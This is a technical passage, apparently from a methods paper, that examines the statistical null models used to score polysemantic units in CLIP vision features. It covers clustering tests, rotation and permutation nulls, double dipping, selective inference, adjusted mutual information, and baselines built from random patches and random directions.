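Both SigClust and the single-peak null need the covariance of the embeddings, and the 50 top patches are too few to estimate it. The covariance matrix has 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 distinct entries, but 50 embeddings contain only 25,600 numbers. Computing the sample covariance also requires subtracting the mean, which makes the 50 vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 49 dimensions. The matrix therefore has rank at most 49 and shows no variance in at least 463 orthogonal directions.

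The 49 eigenvalues that remain are too large. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the limit that Huang and colleagues quote from random matrix theory would put the largest sample eigenvalue near

(1 + √(512/50))² ≈ 18

A Gaussian null with this covariance is far more elongated than the distribution that produced the data. Clusters found in samples from this null therefore look tight, and real clusters don't stand out against them. This is why SigClust with the plain sample covariance gave almost no false positives in Huang and colleagues' simulations but also missed moderately separated groups. Helgeson and Bair use the graphical lasso, which assumes that most pairs of features are unrelated once the other features are taken into account. That assumption suits genes better than the coordinates of an embedding, which have no separate meanings.

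The aligned box has the same problem, because its axes and ranges come from the same 50 points. It would be better to estimate them from a larger sample of patches. The unit's strongest few thousand activations would give a usable estimate, provided that they vary in a similar way to the top 50.

### How often each method finds clusters that aren't there

Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, compared several of these tests on data without structure, together with a new one called ElbowSig. The name refers to the common habit of plotting within-cluster variation against the number of clusters and looking for a bend, or elbow. If H_k is the variation with k clusters, the elbow statistic is

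δ_k = (H_(k−1) − H_k) / (H_k − H_(k+1)) − 1

δ_k is large when the k-th cluster reduces the variation much more than the next one does. The evenly filled line scores 4.4 at two clusters, so a large value alone is weak evidence of clusters. ElbowSig compares δ_k with its values in reference data drawn from either of the gap statistic's two boxes, and computes a p-value for each k.

The table shows how many of 100 datasets each method reported as having more than one cluster. None of the datasets had groups, so every count is a count of false positives. "Corrected" means that ElbowSig adjusted for testing every number of clusters up to ten. The gap statistic is shown with its original rule and with a common alternative that picks the k with the largest gap. SigClust always uses its own Gaussian reference, so its result doesn't depend on the box.

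| Data | Box | ElbowSig, any k | ElbowSig, corrected | Gap, original rule | Gap, largest value | SigClust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2 dimensions | Simple | 22 | 3 | 1 | 89 | 73 |
| Gaussian, 2 dimensions | Simple | 24 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gaussian, 2 dimensions | Aligned | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniform, 20 dimensions | Simple | 28 | 9 | 0 | 55 | 9 |
| Gaussian, 20 dimensions | Simple | 25 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
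| Gaussian, 20 dimensions | Aligned | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

SigClust gives false positives for uniform data in two dimensions because a square cut in half has a cluster index of 0.625, against 0.68 for a round Gaussian cloud, and the test detects the difference. In 20 dimensions the two values are 0.963 and 0.968, and the test rarely detects the difference.

The two gap columns use the same statistic and reference data and differ only in how they choose k. For uniform data in two dimensions, picking the largest gap gives 89 false positives, while the other rule gives 1. When the largest gap is picked, any of nine larger values of k can exceed the gap at k = 1 by chance, and nothing corrects for the number of comparisons. ElbowSig without correction has a similar problem, since nine independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time. PSI similarly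 keeps the largest of four silhouettes.

The original gap rule has the best record in the table, but it sometimes finds too few clusters. It returned a single cluster for 14 of 100 datasets that each had three broad, partly overlapping clusters in five dimensions.

Changing the reference also changes conclusions about real data. Pérez-Reche applied ElbowSig to genetic measurements from 700 people in seven regions of the world. With hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups, a division into two clusters was significant against the simple box, but no division was significant against the aligned box. Both results are valid because each reference assumes a different shape for a single group. A report that a unit's clusters are "significant" is therefore incomplete unless it names the reference.

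### Random rotations as a null for S

For S, Gupta and Kumar describe a null unlike any of these. They apply a random rotation R to the 50 embeddings of a channel, compute the silhouette of the rotated set, and repeat this with 20 rotations. They argue that because rotations preserve distances, any clusters in the rotated set must be due to chance. Rotations do preserve distances, but this means that the rotated set keeps any real clusters present in the original.

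A rotation matrix satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. For any two embeddings z and z′,

(Rz)·(Rz′) = zᵀRᵀRz′ = z·z′

so the cosine distance 1 − z·z′ is the same before and after the rotation. The silhouette of a given division uses only averages of these distances, so it cannot change either. K-means also finds the same division. The centre of a rotated cluster is the rotated centre of the original one, every patch keeps its distance to every centre, and a run that begins from the same patches makes the same assignment at each step. The rotation turns the whole set, clusters included, without moving any patch relative to the others.

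Each of the 20 null scores therefore equals the observed score S. Their mean μ is S and their standard deviation σ is 0. Gupta and Kumar calibrate the score with

Ŝ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = (S − μ) / (σ + ε)

and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With μ = S, z is 0 and Ŝ is 0.5 for every channel, whether its patches form two tight clusters or none. If k-means starts from different patches on each draw, it may sometimes settle on a different division and the null scores may vary a little, but this variation reflects the luck of the starting points and has nothing to do with clusters.

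Gupta and Kumar may have meant to rotate each embedding separately. A random rotation points a fixed vector of length 1 in a random direction, so rotating the embeddings separately replaces them with 50 unrelated directions. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512 ≈ 0.044. All cosine distances are then close to 1, and even the best division has a silhouette of only a few hundredths.

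Almost any real set of image embeddings would exceed the null value, because images vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, a single Gaussian cloud that varies equally in 10 directions and not at all in the other 502 has no groups, but cutting it in half gives a silhouette of about 0.12, several times the null value. Fifty photographs chosen at random would probably pass too. Comparison with this null distinguishes image embeddings from random vectors, but does not test whether a unit has one meaning or several.

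Neither version tests for clusters, but the two would give different results. With one rotation for the whole set, Ŝ is 0.5 everywhere and cannot separate real channels from null ones. With a separate rotation for each patch, Ŝ would separate them almost perfectly. Gupta and Kumar report that Ŝ alone separates the channels of the last stage from the null perfectly, which cannot come from the procedure as they describe it. This is inferred from the wording of their paper, and their code may differ. Separate rotations would explain the result, as would any other null that scatters the patches in all directions.

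Rotating the axes of a layer's activations can still provide a useful null for a different interpretability question, because it changes which images activate each unit most.

### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Some researchers skip the artificial data and use an ordinary significance test to check whether two clusters differ. Statisticians call this double dipping, because it uses the same data to define the clusters and to test them.

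A small calculation shows how badly this can go wrong. Draw 50 numbers from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and split them at the middle, as k-means would. The means of the two halves lie about 1.60 apart, and each half has a standard deviation of about 0.60. The usual t statistic is

t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/25 + 1/25)) ≈ 9.4

which corresponds to a p-value far below one in a billion. The t-test assumes that somebody formed the groups without looking at the numbers, but here the split put every low number in one group and every high number in the other.

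Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, found the same problem in real images. They divided 1,500 handwritten zeros into six clusters with k-means and compared each pair of clusters. The ordinary test gave extremely small p-values for every pair, although the cluster averages all looked like zeros. Some variation among the zeros may be real, since people write the digit in different ways, but the ordinary test would have given small p-values even without it. Chen and Witten note that a leading program for analysing gene activity in single cells also runs such tests, with a warning to interpret the p-values cautiously.

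#### Held-out patches

The simplest way of splitting the patches, forming clusters on one half and testing them on the other, does not solve this problem, as Chen and Witten show. The held-out points need cluster labels, and a researcher normally assigns each point to the nearest cluster. In the bell-curve example, the first half of the data puts the cut near zero, and dividing the held-out numbers at that cut again gives group means about 1.60 apart. In simulations with 100 points and no groups, the test on held-out points still rejected the null hypothesis far too often.

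With 50 points in 512 dimensions, k-means can fit its centres to accidents of the sample, which raises the silhouette even for random directions. Fitting the centres on one half of the patches and computing the silhouette on the other half removes this advantage. The larger problem remains, because part of the silhouette still comes from dividing a continuous cloud into clusters.

A related check is whether both halves give the same clusters. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) developed a method like this, called prediction strength. Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the groups are separate. K-means would split two random samples from the evenly filled line at almost the same place, so the stability score would be high even though the line has no clusters. A stability score therefore needs a null distribution as much as a silhouette score does.

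#### Selective inference

Chen and Witten correct the test itself. Their p-value is the probability of such a large difference between two cluster centres among datasets in which k-means would have found the same clusters. This is called selective inference, because it accounts for how the researcher selected the hypothesis.

To compute the p-value, they move the two clusters towards or away from each other along the line between their centres and leave everything else unchanged. They then find the distances φ between the centres at which k-means would reproduce its original run. Every assignment in the run depends on a comparison of squared distances, which gives a quadratic inequality in φ, and solving all of these inequalities gives the exact set of distances. The p-value compares the observed distance only with distances in this set.

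In one of their examples, with 30 points in two dimensions and three real groups, the observed distance is 4.37 and k-means gives the same clusters for any distance above 3.59. If each of the two clusters holds 10 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a distance above φ is e^(−φ²/0.4) before any correction. The ordinary p-value is then

e^(−4.37²/0.4) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²¹

and the selective one is

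e^(−4.37²/0.4) / e^(−3.59²/0.4) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

The correction multiplies the p-value by about 10¹⁴, but because these groups really are distinct, the result is still highly significant.

For Gaussian data with a known noise level, Chen and Witten prove that the test has exactly the error rate the researcher chooses, such as 5%. In their simulations of 3,000 datasets, each with 150 points, no groups and between 2 and 100 features, the selective p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, while the ordinary ones were too small every time. On 1,000 immune cells of a single type, all five k-means clusters counted as distinct under the ordinary test and none did under the selective test.

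Applying the test to patch embeddings is harder because it assumes equal, independent noise in every direction. For data that violate this, Chen and Witten first apply whitening, a rescaling that gives all directions the same variance. With 50 embeddings in 512 dimensions, whitening with the sample covariance fails. After centring, the vectors normally span exactly 49 dimensions, and equalising the variance in all 49 puts every pair of points at the same distance, √98, which makes two tight clusters indistinguishable from a shapeless cloud. The covariance again has to come from a larger set of patches.

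"Noise" here can only mean the variation among patches that show the same thing, because an encoder gives the same image the same vector every time. If the researcher sets the noise level too low, the test will reject the null hypothesis for a smooth range of dog poses, just as it does for dogs and cars, because the average poses in the two clusters differ.

#### Clusters in a network's latent space

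Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, extend the method to clusters formed on a neural network's output, which is closer to clustering patch embeddings. They test whether an input feature, such as the activity of one gene, differs between clusters that k-means found in the encoder's output. Their encoder is linear within each of many regions of its input space. As the data move along a line, the method finds each point where the encoder switches to a different linear function or k-means changes an assignment, and it collects all the stretches of the line that give the original clusters.

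In simulations without groups, with 10,000 trials per setting, the ordinary test's error rate exceeded 5% in every setting and the corrected test's stayed below 5%. Mizui and colleagues then divided immune cells of one type into three clusters and tested 1,000 genes for each pair of clusters. The ordinary test flagged 426 to 717 genes per pair, and the corrected test flagged 34 to 99. At a cut-off of 0.05, a test would flag about 50 by chance if no gene differed. The 99 flagged genes may reflect real variation within the cell type or data that don't fit the Gaussian assumption, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

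The method doesn't transfer directly to PSI. CLIP's ViT-B/32 contains attention layers and smooth activation functions, so it isn't linear within regions. The input features would be pixels, and a difference in the average brightness of one pixel is of little interest. The top patches were also already selected for activating the unit strongly, and the corrected p-value accounts only for the clustering.

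#### Re-clustering every artificial dataset

Simulation deals with double dipping in a simpler way. If every artificial dataset goes through the same clustering as the real one, its score benefits equally from k-means having chosen the groups. A usable null for S could work as follows:

1. Take at most one patch per photograph, because independent artificial points contain nothing like near-copies.
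2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the embeddings from a few thousand of the unit's strongest patches.
3. Draw 50 vectors from a Gaussian with this mean and covariance, and divide each by its length so that it lies on the sphere like a real embedding.
4. Run k-means exactly as for the real patches, with two, three, four and five clusters and the same number of random starts, and keep the largest silhouette.
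5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 999 times and count how often the artificial score reaches the real one.

If the unit has two meanings, the distance between the two groups adds to the covariance in step 2. This stretches the artificial cloud in the same direction and makes the test harder to pass. The two round groups in 512 dimensions whose centres lie 32 standard deviations apart have a silhouette of about 0.29. A single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, cut in two, has a silhouette of about 0.18. Few artificial sets of 50 would reach 0.29, so the test would still usually detect the two groups.

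## Testing whether clusters match labels or text descriptions better than chance

Clusters can be separate for trivial reasons, such as lighting. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge this limitation of S and rely on the other two scores to show that the clusters are meaningful. Q is the normalized mutual information (NMI) between clusters and class labels, and D measures how clearly one text description fits each cluster. Both can be high by chance, so PSI has its own null for each.

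### Fifty patches from fifty classes

If 50 patches come from 50 different classes, any split into two equal clusters has a Q of 0.30, and any split into five equal clusters has a Q of 0.58, because each patch's class determines its cluster. Shuffling the patches among the clusters doesn't change Q, since each class still has one patch. The null distribution therefore has no spread, and the real score always equals the null average. A researcher also can't use these clusters to learn whether a class such as goldfish tends to fall in one cluster, because that requires at least two patches from the class.

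Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) point out in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* that an algorithm that puts every object in its own group gets the highest possible mutual information with any set of true labels, even though it has found nothing.

The problem is milder, but still present, when classes have several patches each. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, assigned data points to clusters at random, 10,000 times for each number of clusters, and compared the results with a fixed "true" grouping. The average NMI rose steadily with the number of clusters, most visibly when there were few points per cluster. Channels that k-means splits into four or five clusters will therefore tend to have a higher raw Q than channels it splits into two. Scikit-learn's *normalized_mutual_info_score*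 does not adjust for chance, according to its documentation.

### Shuffling the cluster labels

Gupta and Kumar calibrate Q with a permutation null:

1. List the 50 patches, with the class of each photograph and the cluster that k-means chose for it.
2. Shuffle the column of clusters and leave the classes where they are.
3. Compute the NMI of the shuffled list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get 20 null scores, and take their mean μ and standard deviation σ.
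5. Convert Q to Q̂ with the same logistic formula as for S.

The shuffle removes the link between a patch's class and its cluster but keeps the number of patches in each class and in each cluster. Both entropies therefore stay the same, and only the mutual information can change. K-means doesn't use the class labels and would return the same clusters, so it doesn't have to run again for each shuffle, unlike in a null for S.

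This null corrects a misleading result in which a perfect separation of dogs from cars had a lower raw score (0.46) than the arbitrary split into five clusters (0.58). If the dog and car patches all come from different photographs, with five patches for each of the ten classes, shuffling them gives an average score of only 0.07. Of the 126 trillion ways to choose 25 of the 50 patches for one cluster, only 252 keep all ten classes whole. The real score is more than ten standard deviations above the null average, so Q̂ is practically 1. For the arbitrary split, Q equals μ, so Q̂ is 0.5.

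A Q̂ of 0.5 can also mean that the labels contain no information. If all the patches come from one class, the real score and every shuffled score are 0, so Q̂ is 0.5. In that case, as when the patches come from 50 different classes, we can't tell from the data whether the clusters match classes. But PSI multiplies Ŝ, Q̂ and D̂, so the channel gets the same low factor as one whose clusters are unrelated to class.

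Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, object to null models that fix the cluster sizes. K-means fixes only the number of clusters, and the sizes can vary greatly between runs. Gates and Ahn derive null models in which the sizes vary, and show that the choice of null model can change which clusterings look most alike.

Fixed sizes are still the better choice for testing Q. With 50 patches from 50 classes, Q depends only on the cluster sizes and is highest when they are equal. If the sizes varied under the null, an even split would score above the null average only because its clusters are equal in size. The objection is stronger when a researcher uses chance-corrected scores to rank units whose clusters differ in size.

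### Adjusted mutual information

The average over all shuffles has an exact formula, which Vinh and colleagues derived. If class i has a_i patches, cluster j has b_j patches and there are N patches in total, the expected mutual information is

E[I] = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_n P(n) × (n/N) × ln( N n / (a_i b_j) )

Here P(n) is the probability that exactly n patches of class i land in cluster j after a shuffle. It follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also describes drawing coloured balls from a bag without putting them back. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts this average from the score and from its maximum:

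AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½ (H(y) + H(l)) − E[I])

AMI is 1 when the two groupings are identical, and it averages 0 over all shuffles. The later journal version, *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* (2010), stresses that the correction matters most when there are few data points per cluster.

With 50 patches from 50 classes, every a_i is 1, so n can only be 0 or 1. The terms with n = 0 contribute nothing, and n = 1 has probability b_j/N. Adding up the 50 classes gives

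E[I] = Σ_j (b_j/N) ln(N/b_j) = H(l)

This is also the observed mutual information, so AMI is 0 however k-means divides the patches.

| Patches and clusters | Raw NMI | Average NMI after shuffling | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 classes, two arbitrary clusters | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50 classes, five arbitrary clusters | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Five dog and five car classes, separated perfectly | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

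The dogs and cars score only 0.42 because an AMI of 1 would require ten clusters, one for each class. Klede, Schwinn and colleagues (2023), in *FastAMI*, note that the smaller of the two entropies can replace their average in the denominator. For the dogs and cars, the clusters have the smaller entropy, and this version of AMI is 1. It suits PSI better, because a unit with two meanings need not separate the breeds.

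Jerdee and colleagues prefer to divide by the entropy of the true labels alone, so that the score measures how much of the class information the clusters recover. That makes sense for judging a clustering algorithm, but it would penalise the dogs-and-cars channel for ignoring breeds. They also criticise AMI because shuffling mostly produces groupings that spread every class evenly over the clusters, unlike most real groupings. In their tests on networks with known communities, AMI and their own measure ranked algorithms similarly, but AMI indicated more structure when the algorithms had failed to find the communities.

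*Identification of Interpretable Clusters and Associated Signatures in Breast Cancer Single-Cell Data* corrects NMI by dividing it by the NMI obtained after shuffling. With this correction, the dogs and cars would score about 6.6, and both arbitrary splits would score 1. Neither this ratio nor AMI shows how surprising a score is, because that depends on how much the shuffled scores vary.

Standardized mutual information does take the variation into account:

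SMI = (I − E[I]) / √Var[I]

Shuffling doesn't change the denominator of NMI, so this is the same z-score that Gupta and Kumar estimate from 20 shuffles. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) gives an exact formula for the variance, which removes the sampling error. With 20 draws from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 16%. Klede and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is very slow for large datasets because its running time grows with the cube of the number of points. It is still practical for 50 patches.

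AMI also depends on how the clustering algorithm treats points that don't fit any cluster. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) used AMI to compare clustering methods on image embeddings. HDBSCAN scored worst because it puts such points in a separate noise class. Leaving some of a unit's patches unassigned may describe them more accurately, so a low AMI for HDBSCAN isn't always a reason to prefer k-means.

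### Several patches from one photograph

A permutation test assumes that the patches are exchangeable, meaning that if clusters and classes are unrelated, any patch could equally well have had any other patch's cluster. PSI sets no limit on how many patches can come from one photograph. Patches from the same photograph violate the assumption because they share a class and, as near-copies, usually a cluster too.

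Suppose the 50 patches are five near-copies from each of ten photographs, and each photograph belongs to a different class. K-means puts five photographs in each cluster for reasons unrelated to class. As with the dogs and cars, there are ten classes of five patches, and no class is split between clusters. The raw Q is therefore 0.46, the shuffled average is 0.07 and Q̂ is almost 1. But there are only ten independent items, each the only one of its class. If the researcher shuffles whole photographs instead, every shuffle gives a Q of 0.46, and Q̂ is 0.5.

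The same problem arises with sequences. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) compares four nulls for how closely brain activity follows a natural stimulus. Shuffling individual time points removed the smoothness of the signal and so gave by far the narrowest null distribution, which makes ordinary chance correlations look significant.

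*A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025), which analyses what infants see at mealtimes, shuffles image labels individually and in blocks of consecutive images from the same meal. The blocks preserve the similarity between images taken moments apart. A null for S must limit top patches to one per photograph, which also solves the problem of similarity between patches from the same photograph.

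### Shuffling many concepts at once

A researcher may want to test a unit against many labels that overlap, such as "animal", "dog" and a breed name. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) use a permutation null that allows for such overlap. They study TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, on records of emergency department visits. Their concepts are diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, for example "signs and symptoms", "shock" and "cardiogenic shock".

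Each pair of a neuron and a concept (here, a diagnosis) has two scores. Saliency is the normalized mutual information (NMI) between the neuron's activations and the presence of the diagnosis. Selectivity is that saliency divided by the sum of the neuron's saliencies for all concepts.

The labels form a table with one row per visit and one column per concept. Knauer and colleagues shuffle the row numbers once and apply the new order to every column, so each visit's diagnoses stay together but are paired with the activations from a different visit. Shuffling each column separately would create impossible visits, in which a patient has cardiogenic shock but not shock. It would also distort the null for selectivity, because a neuron that responds to one diagnosis will usually have some saliency for related ones, and all of these saliencies count in the denominator.

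After correcting for the number of tests, Knauer and colleagues found that less than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient and selective for specific concepts. The analysis covered 192 neurons in each of the network's 24 layers, so fewer than 50 of the 4,608 neurons met this standard.

The selectivity scores depended on the list of concepts. The broadest level had 24 codes and the narrowest had 354, and the broad codes had higher selectivity because their denominators add up fewer terms. A permutation null can show which scores exceed chance for a given list, but it doesn't make scores from different lists comparable.

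The same shuffle would work for photographs with labels at several levels. It also accounts for near-copies if each row is a photograph and all its patches move with it.

### Two nulls for text distinctness

D depends on the gap between each cluster's two best text matches. Gupta and Kumar describe two ways to get a null for D, either measuring the gap against text embeddings "from a completely unrelated domain" or "shuffling the text-embedding assignments". They treat the two as interchangeable and don't say which one produced their results.

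#### Shuffled prompts

Taken literally, shuffling the assignments only swaps the names of the text embeddings, which can't change D. Suppose a cluster's similarities are 0.31 for "dog", 0.26 for "wolf" and 0.22 for "fox". After the shuffle, 0.31 may belong to "fox", but the two highest values are still 0.31 and 0.26, so the gap is still 0.05. The same holds for every cluster and every shuffle when the gap is computed over the whole prompt set. Each null score then equals D, so D̂ is 0.5 for every channel, just as Ŝ is when one rotation turns all the embeddings together.

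Gupta and Kumar measure how well D̂ alone separates real channels from null ones by the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen null one. They report 0.87 for the last stage of the network and 0.82 for the stage before it. If every channel had a D̂ of 0.5, this probability would be 0.5, so their results must come from some other procedure.

They may have shuffled the numbers inside each text embedding. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) does something similar to test measures of geometry. It randomly reorders the coordinates of its vectors, using a different order for each experimental condition. When testing whether a classifier can read labels from the vectors, it shuffles the labels instead.

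Reordering the coordinates of each prompt's vector would change the gaps, but the reordered vectors would no longer represent any text. A higher score for the real prompts than for the reordered vectors would show that CLIP's text and image vectors are aligned, which is the purpose of CLIP's training.

#### Prompts from an unrelated domain

Replacing the prompts changes only the vocabulary, not the patches or clusters. If the new prompts were legal terms, for instance, "dog" would stand out in the original list for a cluster of dogs, but probably no legal term would. Most of the original concepts, however, are names of the classes the photographs come from, so almost any coherent group of these photographs would match a term in that list more clearly than it would match a legal term, whichever unit selected the group.

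The outcome also depends on the length of the new list, because the gap between the two highest similarities tends to be smaller in a longer list. If similarities were independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap would be about 0.36 standard deviations with 100 prompts and 0.27 with 1,602. The repeated templates in the original list also shrink its gaps, so a new list without them would tend to have larger gaps. For a fair comparison, the new list would need as many concepts as the original, as different from one another, in the same templates.

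*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests claims about how models explain themselves, uses two nulls. The first compares the effect of a direction in a model's internal states with the effects of random directions that have the same covariance as those states, to test whether any typical direction has the effect. The second repeats the whole fitting procedure with shuffled labels, to test whether the procedure alone produces the effect. Only the shuffled-label null was strict enough to discriminate.

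#### Shuffled patches

A better null for D would come from assigning the patches at random to clusters of the original sizes, averaging each cluster again and recomputing the gaps over the same prompts. This keeps the patches and the vocabulary and removes only the original grouping.

In the example with dogs and cars, each random cluster contains both, so its average lies between them. "Dog" and "car" then fit about equally well and the gap is small, so the real clusters should score higher. For a channel that responds only to dog faces, random clusters would have roughly the same gap as the real ones. The test would still be somewhat too easy to pass, because k-means, unlike random assignment, chooses groups that differ in CLIP's space, such as close-ups and distant views.

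### Clusters that come from the encoder

The permutation null for Q tests whether clusters and classes are independent. Clusters of CLIP embeddings of photographs are rarely independent of class, regardless of which unit selected the photographs. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) passed images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which no unit had selected, through CLIP and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. Most classes formed clearly separate clusters, with some overlap among similar animals such as dogs, cats, horses and deer.

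Suppose a channel responds to orange and yellow surfaces, and its top patches are 25 goldfish and 25 school buses. CLIP places the fish far from the buses, so k-means separates them perfectly, Q is 1 and no shuffle gives a Q near 1. Q̂ is then nearly 1, although the channel responds to a single feature. Every shuffle keeps the same clusters, so comparing Q with the shuffles can't show that the clusters come from CLIP.

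Gupta and Kumar found that Q̂ alone ranks a real channel above a null one 93% of the time in the last stage and 89% in the stage before it. They take this as evidence that many neurons have structure that matches class labels. But CLIP's own grouping of photographs could produce the same figures. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would need the Q of patch sets that the unit did not select.

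D has the same problem, and using CLIP for both clustering and naming makes it worse. Because CLIP learned to match images with captions, images with different captions tend to lie far apart in its embedding space. K-means divides the patches along these differences, and D then checks whether CLIP's text vectors can name the resulting groups. *Image Clustering via the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2023) organises large image collections by clustering them with CLIP's image encoder and naming the clusters with its text encoder. This produces meaningful groups of everyday photographs and of paintings, and PSI counts the same kind of success as evidence about a unit.

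Clustering with a different encoder would make the naming step more independent and could also change the clusters considerably. *I Spy With My Little Eye* (2024) grouped the same images using several encoders, and the groups from CLIP were the least similar to the others. But other encoders also place images of the same kind of object close together, so a match with class labels would still be weak evidence about the unit.

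Another approach, used by ConceptTracer, tests the unit's activations directly against the labels, without an encoder or clusters. In vision, *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) estimates the probability that a unit responds more strongly to a random image with a concept than to a random image without it. This probability is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney U test, a standard comparison of two groups, so each label comes with a p-value.

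*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applied the same test to a layer of 64 neurons. For 32 of them, at least 80% of the images that showed the proposed concept activated the neuron, and 29 of those 32 neurons also passed the test at a cut-off of 0.05. A neuron that passes can still respond to images without its concept. The neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active for 95% of the images of snowy mountains and 53% of the other images.

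Such a test can link a unit to a concept without using CLIP, but it can't show how many functions the unit has. The channel for orange and yellow surfaces would pass the test for both "goldfish" and "school bus".

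## Comparing a unit with random images, random directions and untrained networks

PSI's three nulls all keep the patches that a channel selected, so they can't show what scores CLIP and k-means would give to patches selected in some other way. To find out, a researcher has to replace the unit and then embed, cluster and score the new patches exactly as before. At least four replacements are possible, and each supports a different claim.

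| What replaces the unit | What stays the same | What a higher score for the real unit supports | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches, matched for class and crop size | Class mix, encoder, clustering | The unit's preferences within classes affect its clusters | Embedding the new crops |
| Random directions in the same layer | Everything the layer has learned | The unit differs from an arbitrary mixture of units | One pass over the images, then arithmetic |
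| Units in a network with random weights | Images, architecture, choice of the strongest responses | Training contributed to the score | One pass over the images per random network |
| Units in a network trained on shuffled labels | The same, plus the training procedure | Learning the true classes contributed to the score | One full training run per network |

### Random patch sets

The simplest replacement is 50 photographs drawn at random from the whole collection, but this changes too much. With 200 classes of equal size, 50 random photographs will come from about 44 different classes, whereas those of a selective channel may come from ten. Q depends on the number of classes even when the clusters are arbitrary, so the two sets could differ in Q for that reason alone. It is better to match the real set patch by patch:

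1. Note the class of the photograph behind each real patch, and the position and size of the crop.
2. Replace the patch with a crop of the same position and size from a random photograph of the same class.
3. If several real patches share a photograph, take their replacements from a single photograph too.
4. Embed, cluster and score the 50 replacements in the same way as the real patches.
5. Repeat this 999 times and count how often the replacements score at least as high.

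The channel for orange and yellow surfaces no longer stands out against this null. CLIP would separate almost any 25 goldfish images from any 25 school bus images, so nearly every matched set also has a Q of 1.

The same would happen to a channel that really has two unrelated meanings, goldfish and school buses. Matching the classes keeps the difference that makes this channel polysemantic, so the null can't test for polysemanticity. It can only show that a channel's selectivity within each class makes the clusters more separate than the classes alone would. This can happen without a second meaning. If a channel responds most strongly to goldfish seen from the side, its top goldfish patches will resemble one another more than random goldfish patches do, which raises the silhouette.

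A looser version keeps the number of classes and the number of patches in each, but picks the classes at random. For the goldfish and buses, each artificial set would have 25 patches from each of two random classes. CLIP can probably separate most such pairs, so a Q of 1 would be common here too. The silhouette is more useful, and a low value can be as informative as a high one. The patches of a channel that responds to ten breeds of dog should form less distinct clusters than patches from ten random classes. A silhouette in the lower tail of this null is some evidence that the channel's classes are related.

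Random patches never pass through the network under study. If the patches are whole photographs, as they seem to be for PSI's last stage, CLIP needs to embed the collection only once, and every random set can reuse the stored embeddings. Smaller crops require more computation. Drawing 50 crops 999 times for each of 2,048 channels produces about 100 million crops, so in practice channels would have to share a pool of crops from each class.

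### Random directions in the same layer

At each position, a random direction replaces a channel's activation with a weighted sum of the activations of all 2,048 channels in the last stage, a_1 to a_2048:

v·a = v_1 a_1 + v_2 a_2 + … + v_2048 a_2048

The researcher draws the random direction's weights from a normal distribution and scales them so that their squares add up to 1. The top patches come from the 50 positions with the highest weighted sums. This control keeps everything the layer has learned, as well as the effects of selecting extreme responses and of taking several patches from one photograph. It removes only the special role of the single unit.

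A unit that scores no higher than random directions on an index like PSI may still be polysemantic. A random direction mixes 2,048 units, so its top patches may well show several unrelated things too. A unit with one clear meaning may score below the random directions, so the comparison should be two-tailed.

Random directions are a weak baseline when some channels vary much more than others. Suppose 20 of the 2,048 channels have a hundred times the variance of the rest, and all are uncorrelated. These 20 then account for about half the variance of a typical random direction. Different directions will often select the same photographs, so the null distribution will be less varied than expected from the number of draws. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation before combining them removes this imbalance.

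The mixtures also need the same processing as whatever they are compared with. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, which scores learned features in a language model, notes that these features have an offset and a cut-off at zero that suppress weak activations, while plain neurons and random directions don't. With the offset removed, the learned features still scored higher than both. PSI avoids most of this problem because subtracting a constant and cutting off low values doesn't change which 50 positions rank highest.

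If the researcher stores the activations, a single pass over the images is enough for any number of directions. The activations for 100,000 photographs, with 49 positions each and four bytes per number, take up about 40 gigabytes.

### Why two early experiments disagreed

The comparison with random directions is older than most interpretability scores. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the practice of interpreting single units from the images that activate them most. They picked the images that maximised a unit's activation, then those that maximised a random combination of units, using only images that the network had not seen in training. They did this first with a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits and then with AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs.

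In both cases, the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. One unit for digits appeared to respond to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction appeared to respond to a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random combinations of units for studying what a layer represents, and that the layer's space as a whole carries the meaning.

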